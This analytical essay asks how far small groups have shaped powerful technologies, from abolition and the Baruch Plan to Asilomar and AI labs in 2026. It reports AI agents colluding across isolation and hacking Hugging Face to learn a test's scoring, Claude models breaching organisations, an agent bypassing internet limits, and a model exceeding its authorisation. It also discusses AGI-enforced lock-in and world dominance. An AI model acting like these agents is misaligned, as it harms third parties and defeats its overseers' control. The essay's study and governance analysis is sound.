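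President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs while the controls were set up, and the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not proceed without Soviet agreement.

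*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can back a scheme it doesn't want because it expects a rival to refuse and take the blame. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, radical proposals are easier to take seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is a sense of crisis in international affairs. The plan failed even though both conditions were present in 1946.

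A gentler version might have kept the talks going longer. But Stalin probably would not have accepted inspectors or given up the bomb while the Americans had one, and many in Congress would have opposed handing it over. The consultants therefore influenced American policy but had very little effect on the outcome.

Scientists had more success with domestic rules. Szilard and hundreds of others lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. But the same law also imposed strict secrecy and ended cooperation with Britain, neither of which the scientists had asked for. Britain soon decided to build its own bomb, though it might well have done so anyway.

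### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give the gut bacterium *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg put the experiment off.

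In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most of the signatories hoped to do this research themselves.

About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They argued for days over whether any rules were necessary. On the last evening the lawyers explained that a laboratory could face ruinous lawsuits if someone was hurt, which seems to have helped the group agree. The group recommended that most experiments restart with precautions matched to their risk. Riskier work would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive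 outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. We know of no laboratory that broke the moratorium, but researchers did break the later rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed its results and started again with approved material. The public learned about the violation months later from a journalist.

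Researchers soon found evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in people and that most of the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most routine work. A looser version of the guidelines is still in force. By 1982, companies were selling insulin made by bacteria.

If Berg's group had done nothing, somebody else would probably have warned about the risks. Scientists at a conference in 1973 had already voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. Without any pause, biologists would have done some experiments months or years earlier, and probably nobody would have been hurt. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the whole thing a mistake. But the signatories couldn't have known in 1974 that the experiments were probably safe, and a short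 delay was reasonable if there was even a small chance of spreading a new disease.

The pause may also have affected whether the NIH or Congress made the rules. Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s but passed none, and the NIH guidelines made it easier to do nothing. Without the guidelines, Congress might have passed a law that would have been much harder to relax when the evidence changed.

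The outcome was close to what the organisers wanted, partly because they had kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. In those years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret organisation called Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. The Asilomar guidelines, written for university laboratories, could not have stopped that work.

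People who call for pauses in AI development often cite Asilomar, but some of the conditions that helped it were temporary. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions need to act early, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research. In 1974 the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Herbert Boyer, another signatory, co-founded Genentech two years later.

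About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers put biological weapons on the agenda this time, along with artificial intelligence and synthetic cells. Participants also discussed a December 2024 warning in which 38 scientists urged researchers not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards such cells themselves. Nobody could yet make one, and few people stood to profit from doing so soon, which gives this group some of the advantages Berg's had.

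### Competition, detection and allies

The table compares the conditions that each group faced.

| | Slave trade | Atomic energy | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Strong, but rivalry with foreign planters helped to pass the 1806 law | Very strong, first in war and then between two great powers | Mostly between university laboratories |
| Could others see violations? | Often, because ships had to cross the sea | Rarely, without inspectors inside each country | Sometimes, because the field was small and people talked |
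| Powerful allies | A sympathetic government and later the navy | Many for building the bomb, few for restraint | The NIH, universities and journals |
| How long the result lasted | The British ban has lasted since 1807 | The 1939 secrecy lasted weeks, and the control plan never took effect | Seven months for the full moratorium, decades for looser rules |

Of the cases here, Szilard's career comes closest to a comparison that holds the person constant. People listened to him more readily when he asked a government to compete than when he asked for restraint. The letter to Roosevelt at least produced a committee, whereas his first attempt at secrecy failed and the report from Chicago changed nothing. Secrecy later succeeded because it had become a way of competing with Germany.

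The antislavery campaigners used rivalry in a similar way in 1806. They could not persuade West Indian planters that the slave trade was wrong, so they supported a law that would hurt the planters' competitors. Refusing a profitable trade was hard to sustain, as Dafoe's theory would predict. Britain managed it because it was rich enough to bear the cost and had a navy strong enough to impose the ban on other countries. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate the cost at nearly 2% of national income a year from 1807 to 1867.

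Enforcement seems to matter more than detection. The NIH had no patrols, but it could withdraw a laboratory's funding, which most academic biologists depended on. The navy could seize a ship. In 1939 Szilard knew that Joliot-Curie had published, but he could do nothing about it.

The guidelines on recombinant DNA stayed strict for only about three years. That was a good result for Berg's group, though it would have been a poor one for the antislavery committee. Berg's group had asked for caution until the risks were clearer, and the rules loosened as the evidence came in.

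### The groups that history forgot

These three cases are famous, which makes them a misleading sample. Small groups try to change history all the time, and most of those that fail leave few records. Suppose that 100 groups try and ten succeed. If historians remember all ten successes but only one failure in ten, they will know of nineteen groups, more than half of which succeeded. The success rate among those nineteen would be about five times the true rate.

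In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and gave it to their local Quaker meeting. The meeting passed it to a higher one, which passed it to the highest, which declined to act. People forgot about the protest until somebody found the document in 1844. We know about these four men because the Quakers kept good archives and the men's cause later won. We would probably be less likely to know about a group that protested against something we still accept.

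The people who succeed also write much of the history, so historians have had to judge the importance of Clarkson and Wilberforce partly from books written to establish it. Clarkson published his account a year after the Act, with a map that showed earlier opponents of slavery, himself among them, as streams flowing into a great river. When Wilberforce's sons published a biography of their father in 1838, they played down Clarkson's part, and Clarkson published a reply.

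The bias can also run the other way, because a quiet warning that works may leave no disaster to investigate or campaign to remember. Pollack's telephone call to Berg is well known because of what Berg did next. Other scientists have presumably dropped dangerous experiments after similar calls that neither person had reason to record.

Historians can reduce these problems by starting from records made before the result was known. Parliament recorded the eleven defeats of abolition bills as carefully as the final victory. A list of every petition to Parliament in the 1780s, or of every request by scientists for a pause in research, would include the causes that failed. Researchers could then ask how often such groups got what they wanted, and whether the successful ones had done anything different or had just happened to be active when the government changed.

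## What small groups have changed in AI development so far

AI companies and their staff make many of their promises in public, so we can track those public promises from the start and count the failures as well as the successes. A company achieves less by holding back if another developer would soon build the same thing.

### How soon a rival catches up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

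The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times. Some of these changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Globaia, a website that plots the same data, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023, so a company held the lead for a little over three months on average.

If OpenAI, the leading company at the time, had never released GPT-5.5 Pro, people would have waited less than seven weeks for a model about as capable. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 and scored 161.3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after 47 days, and it scored 161.0. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

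A company deciding whether to leave the race to build AGI doesn't know whether it would have come first. Suppose it has a 30% chance of building AGI first, and would be three months ahead of the next company if it did. Leaving would delay the first AGI by 0.3 × 3 months on average, or about four weeks.

The delay would be longer if several companies stopped together. Open-weight models would remain available even if every company that keeps its models private stopped, because anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best model in the world in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5%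 of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

The stricter figure is probably the better guide. Open models trailed by about eight points on average. The highest score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so an eight-point gap equals about six months of progress at that pace. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

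An agreement among American companies alone would leave out their Chinese competitors. Every top-ranked model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. So even a complete halt in the United States might delay when AI reaches a given level of ability by less than a year.

### What the gaps leave out

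These estimates assume that the followers would keep up their pace if the leaders stopped, which is doubtful. Followers read the leaders' papers, train on the outputs of their models and learn which expensive experiments were worth running. Without a leader, they would have to find out more of this for themselves, so the delay could be longer than the current gap between them. But a company that stopped would also free its researchers to work for competitors, which would shorten the delay.

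The measurements may also be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't score unreleased ones.

Abstaining could also persuade other companies to do the same, or give a government the evidence it needs to regulate. Suppose a company's withdrawal has a 10% chance of leading to a rule that delays everyone by a year. That adds an average delay of 1.2 months, which is more than the four weeks gained from the withdrawal itself. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows why the example a company sets can matter more than the work it gives up.

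The index also compares models only by what they can do. A company that leaves the race gives up its influence, through documents such as Claude's constitution, over how the leading models behave. Losing that influence could matter more than a few weeks' delay.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Four of them could therefore dismiss him without consulting the company's investors.

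There is little evidence that the four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman were trying to slow AI down, though people often describe it that way. A law firm that reviewed the decision in 2024 attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of OpenAI's work. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors seem to have wanted to make their oversight work, which might or might not have changed what OpenAI built.

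The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not make the decision last without the staff's support. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

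The directors' attempt to remove Altman had a large effect, but the opposite of the one they intended, because he ended up with a friendlier board. They could perhaps have held out, but then most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft and continued the same research there.

Leaving a company can have mixed results too. *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, points to the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, some of whom wanted to build AI with more attention to safety. It argues that such companies put pressure on the ones their founders left. This is plausible, but Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI both by setting examples that OpenAI later followed and by building the model that overtook GPT-4 after its year in the lead. Nobody has shown which of these mattered more.

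### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by the harm they could do. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. METR, a small nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had been promoting such policies.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments in Seoul that they would write one. We can't be sure that Anthropic's example caused this, because governments were also asking for such policies. But a few people at METR and Anthropic had a written proposal ready when companies needed one, which probably affected what the other companies wrote.

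The promise itself lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leads in Epoch's data are so short that Anthropic may rarely have a significant one. The new version therefore drops the requirement to stop when stopping would set the company back, which is when such a promise is most useful.

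A reasonable defence of the change is that a company without a lead delays the technology very little by stopping alone, and may lose customers to a less careful rival. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic was further behind. The original promise was valuable mainly because others might copy it, and a company that drops a demanding promise gives its rivals a reason to drop theirs.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models. METR reviewed several of these over the following months, which gave the two organizations some useful experience of working together before the events of that summer.

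### The intrusion and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

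Employees of AI companies also published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" that July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an essay almost the same title. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the letter helped shape the debate. The letter came out in the same month as the intrusion, so we can't tell from the dates which did more to change executives' minds.

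OpenAI responded to the intrusion by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably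 kept to what people had authorised it to do.

Executives can impose pauses like these in a day, without any rival's agreement. The two-week pause was short compared with the seven weeks a model typically stays in the lead, so it probably did little to change when the industry reaches any given level of capability. Its main effect would be to put safeguards in place before further gains in capability, if OpenAI used the time to install ones it would otherwise have added later or not at all.

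It is also unclear how much choice OpenAI had. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. Any management might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back for those reasons. Dafoe similarly argues that companies would have adopted human feedback sooner or later because customers wanted it.

### What became of the evaluators

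In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then companies would coordinate the pace of development, and finally countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and said that evaluators would have "employee-like access".

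OpenAI matched this offer easily because letting evaluators in slows a company down very little. A promise to slow down would have been much harder to match, and neither company made one. Amodei's proposal therefore had its quickest effect on evaluator access, the part that did least to change the pace of development.

The details took longer to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in some of the talks.

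In the same month, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on employees to tell them where to look would learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

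Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups taking part. One was Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers and set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The METR and Apollo teams have six people each.

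| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Freely with an approved list of people; others only after involving OpenAI |
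| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

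The other three groups at OpenAI have different tasks. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

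In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx agrees. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

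Anthropic has therefore taken the first of Amodei's steps, though only for one evaluator. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, outside groups still need the company's approval before they publish. OpenAI has done part of what Altman promised.

Even full access might not achieve much. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but regulators choose and pay those examiners and can act on what they find, while each AI company currently chooses its own evaluators. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that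 Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. We can't judge this yet, because neither programme had run for two months by the end of November. The clearest test would be evaluators objecting to a training run that the company wants to continue.

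### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the accord when they announced their evaluators. OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but Altman had made his promise 17 days before the signing.

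The accord could help the promises last, because a company that quietly ended its programme would now be breaking its word to a president as well as to the public. It may also have lowered the standard. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord and left out Altman's earlier promise. The accord calls for an outside evaluator but not for giving that evaluator an employee's level of access, so a company can satisfy it with much less than Altman had offered.

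The accord doesn't require the slower pace that Amodei wanted. According to CNBC, Trump praised the executives for policing themselves and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. Government support widened agreement on the mildest part of Amodei's plan but didn't advance the rest.

### Preparation or accident

All this happened within a few months of the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the letters, essays and nonprofits made any difference. A shock of that size might have forced some response regardless of what anyone had written.

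The timing supports this view. Anthropic had been weakening its promises before the summer, and CNBC reported in October that the evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. METR and Apollo had the same arguments in the spring but achieved much less with them. In Soifer's terms, the intrusion looks like a permissive condition.

Some people had prepared for such a moment, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside groups usually tested a model shortly before its release, too late to catch a problem like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents were taking part in an internal test. Researchers had been making this criticism since at least January 2024, and METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release. Anthropic had been building its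 system of outside evaluators since 2025, according to Infobae.

The most notorious incident was OpenAI's, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic conceded more. It gave its evaluators wider access sooner and accepted that it could not veto what they published. If the incidents had determined the response, we would expect OpenAI to have conceded the most. This is only one comparison, and the companies differ in many other ways. For example, Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, so openness may be easier for it. Still, the comparison suggests that the people in charge had some choice in how they responded, even if events forced them to respond.

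OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure. California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general, citing 80 incidents, called a loss of control. The prospect of lawsuits probably helped keep OpenAI from dropping its programme, but the November suit can't have prompted it, since the company had said in October that it was finalising contracts with evaluators.

Without METR, Apollo and their earlier papers, the companies would probably still have paused after the intrusion, because their agents were out of control. They would probably also have invited outsiders in eventually, since banks and airlines already have inspectors and somebody would have suggested copying them. But they would have had to find people who could test a frontier model for deception, and training such a team takes years. Anthropic had METR staff in its offices about a month after Amodei's promise.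 Without that preparation, this might have taken a year, and by then the public might have lost interest.

On this reading, the small groups had little influence over whether anything would happen in 2026, but a good deal over what did happen. Similarly, the antislavery campaigners couldn't bring down a government, but they had a bill ready when one fell. Their bill became a law, which a navy enforced, and the small groups in AI don't yet have a law with that kind of enforcement.

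### Who believes they have influence

A Brookings essay argues that technical staff have more power than executives to change AI's direction because they are so hard to replace. It cites an unnamed technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. The essay also says that executives agree in private about how powerful these employees are, but it names no executives.

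The essay's main example, Altman's return, also shows the limits of the idea. More than 700 employees acted together, in line with their own financial interests, and a large investor was ready to hire them. The three people OpenAI fired in October 2026 had none of these advantages. The essay acknowledges that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because executives control the budgets and others will replace anyone who resigns.

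Employees may have more influence when they leave publicly. CNBC reports that Amodei wrote an essay calling for a slower pace after researchers left Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten human survival. Their departures may have prompted the essay, though he could have been planning it already.

There is little systematic evidence about how much influence people in the field think they have. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12 decision makers in universities, governments, businesses and civil society. Most felt able to make major changes in their own institutions, especially after an outside shock. A rabbi, for instance, described moving services online within days when the pandemic began. But a senator said he had little influence over the people he worked with, and a policymaker at an AI research institute also reported having very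 little influence.

Mackenzie and colleagues call the study preliminary and don't claim that its findings apply more widely. It covers people who deal with AI in their work, but none of those it portrays runs a frontier developer. It also measures how much power people feel they have, which can differ from how much they actually have. OpenAI's directors presumably felt powerful when they fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

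The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a broader claim in Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025). He argues that a small group of companies and executives is making four choices on everybody's behalf:

- They are trying to build AGI instead of tools that people use.
- They aim to automate work instead of giving workers new abilities.
- They build very large general models instead of specialised ones.
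- They treat AI as a contest between the United States and China instead of a field for cooperation.

Acemoglu thinks the alternatives are technically feasible, and at least one other direction has worked before. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers should work as partners. That approach led to the mouse, the hyperlink and much else that people use every day.

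His explanation of the present direction is partly structural, which weakens the claim that executives are free to choose. He says technology companies know how to make money from automation and advertising, while the market for tools that assist workers is less clear. If so, an executive who chose differently would lose business to one who didn't. He also blames the ideology that machines should surpass people, which a few executives could presumably abandon. But he doesn't show how much the ideology matters compared with the profits.

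Acemoglu proposes a tax on digital advertising, a market in which companies pay for data, and changes to the tax rules that now favour machines over workers. These would alter what is profitable for every company at once. His argument is therefore better evidence that governments could redirect AI than that any one company could.

Licklider's career suggests that a small group would need public money, a clear idea of what it wants, and no company racing to build the alternative. He had all three after he joined the Pentagon's research agency in 1962, where he could pay for the research he believed in, including early work by Douglas Engelbart, who went on to invent the mouse.

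## Whether advanced AI would make early influence last

Licklider's influence on computing has lasted about sixty years, and the British ban on slave trading has lasted more than two hundred. Some religions are over two thousand years old, though their founders might not recognise much of them today. A group that hoped to shape the next million years would have no precedent. But history may be a poor guide if advanced AI removes the causes of change that weakened earlier efforts.

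### Why the past could mislead

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that constant change in the past doesn't prove that change will continue forever. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel spins, but the ball always settles in one slot.

MacAskill gives two reasons why early influence might last longer than it has in the past. First, rulers have always died, and they couldn't choose their successors' values or build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New technology could remove those limits. Second, rulers have faced surprises, such as inventions, droughts, rebellions and foreign armies, and advanced AI could help them predict and prevent most of these. Even inventions would stop if a society reached technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it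 can. MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of these changes within years or decades, so the future could quite suddenly go from open to largely settled.

In the model with two valleys, random pushes keep knocking the ball about. If the pushes get weaker, the ball stays in whichever valley it happens to be in.

We know that a roulette wheel will stop because we understand friction. To know that a society will settle, we would have to show that every important cause of change will fade, since even one that remains might unsettle everything else. MacAskill doesn't claim to have shown this, but he estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

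The estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Even if it is right, two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100. The estimate also covers how much events will settle, intentionally or not, so a war that nobody wanted could reduce the variance as much as a carefully planned treaty.

### Institutions that AGI enforces

The most detailed account of lasting control is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Suppose that one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. In MacAskill's summary, it could:

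- train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
- give that AGI control of the police and the army, or build every military robot to obey the constitution;
- store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all;
- restart the original copy from time to time and use it to check whether later ones have drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

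Using several copies of an AI system protects against random errors. If three copies judge a case independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. But copies of one system share its flaws, and an argument that misleads one of them may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its AGIs away from confusing situations, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. This might preserve the original values, but the institution would get worse at handling anything new. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that a system too rigid to change might not survive a problem its founders hadn't foreseen.

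The plan assumes that developers can give an AGI exactly the goal they want and confirm that it still has that goal. They can't do this reliably yet, as shown by the models that turned malicious after training on bad car advice. The plan also assumes that nobody can steal, alter or destroy enough of the copies to matter. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, not that those powers would want to.

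Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. An AGI-enforced treaty could bind both at once, whereas under the Baruch Plan each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, probably by examining their internal workings. That would require far better tools than researchers have now.

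### Rulers who don't die and successors made to order

An autocrat's death is one of the few events that measurably change how a country develops. A ruler who could stop ageing or copy his mind into a computer would remove this source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

This assumes that the copies would be accurate and would cooperate. Stalin was unwilling to share power, so copies of him might each want to be in charge. A single ruler who lived for a very long time would avoid that problem but would still need loyal guards, human or artificial. His values might also change over the centuries, in which case his long life would keep him in power but not his original values.

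Values can also last without any particular ruler. Parents can't decide what their children will believe, and new generations have often rejected old ideas. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences. A dictator whose citizens were built to admire him would not need to spy on them. Even a free society might train each new generation of minds to share its moral views, including the mistaken ones, and so lose one of the ways people have corrected their errors. For this to work, the designers' control over values must be precise and survive whatever the new minds learn later. If outsiders could retrain those minds, the designers would also have to stop them from doing so.

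People might eventually be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious believer could choose permanent certainty, or add a preference that protects itself, such as wanting to obey a teacher and wanting to go on wanting this. Others might give in to social pressure to make the same change. Anyone doing this would need a very good understanding of brains or neural networks, and protection against people who wanted to make the edits for them. The effect on the world would be small unless those who edited themselves also held power for a very long time.

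### Power without rivals

Competition between countries has overturned many political systems. If one country or group came to dominate the world, it would no longer have to adapt to rivals or fear invasion. MacAskill thinks a small lead in AI could turn into such dominance, because AI might make capability grow faster and faster.

A simple equation shows how. Let x be a country's capability, and suppose that it grows at a rate equal to its own square:

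dx/dt = x²

The solution is x = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which growth would become infinite if nothing interfered. If T is 10 years for the leader and 11 years for its rival, the leader starts 10% ahead. It is twice as capable as the rival after nine years and 11 times as capable after 9.9 years. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would still be 10% ahead.

So far, no AI company has pulled away from the others like this, and the top model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks. The equation leaves out that followers can copy leaders. Dominance would become more likely if the leader could keep its methods secret, so the argument depends on good security as well as accelerating growth. The leader's AI systems would also have to stay loyal to it. Even then, a dictator might later give up power, although MacAskill doubts that someone who never has to answer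 critics would reflect much on his values. He also thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic.

Several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, so lasting control doesn't require a single winner. MacAskill's main example is the settlement of space. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would supply enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to all the galaxies within reach. If nobody could capture a star system from its owners, the first division of the stars might last, whether it came from a race, an auction or a treaty.

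In this case the early choice could last even if nobody tried to control the distant future. The settlers would only have to keep their property or pass it to their heirs. But the argument assumes that defence would permanently keep its advantage over attack, and castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary one. It also assumes that the machines sent to other stars would keep obeying whoever launched them.

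### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government might not need all these technologies at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is fairly sure of staying in power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty.

Suppose that each stage succeeds with a probability of 0.9. Ten stages last 10,230 years in total, and the chance of surviving them all is:

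0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A government that faced the same 10% risk every ten years would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of lasting as long. The doubling helps so much because it halves the yearly risk from each stage to the next, from about 1% in the first to about 0.002% in the tenth.

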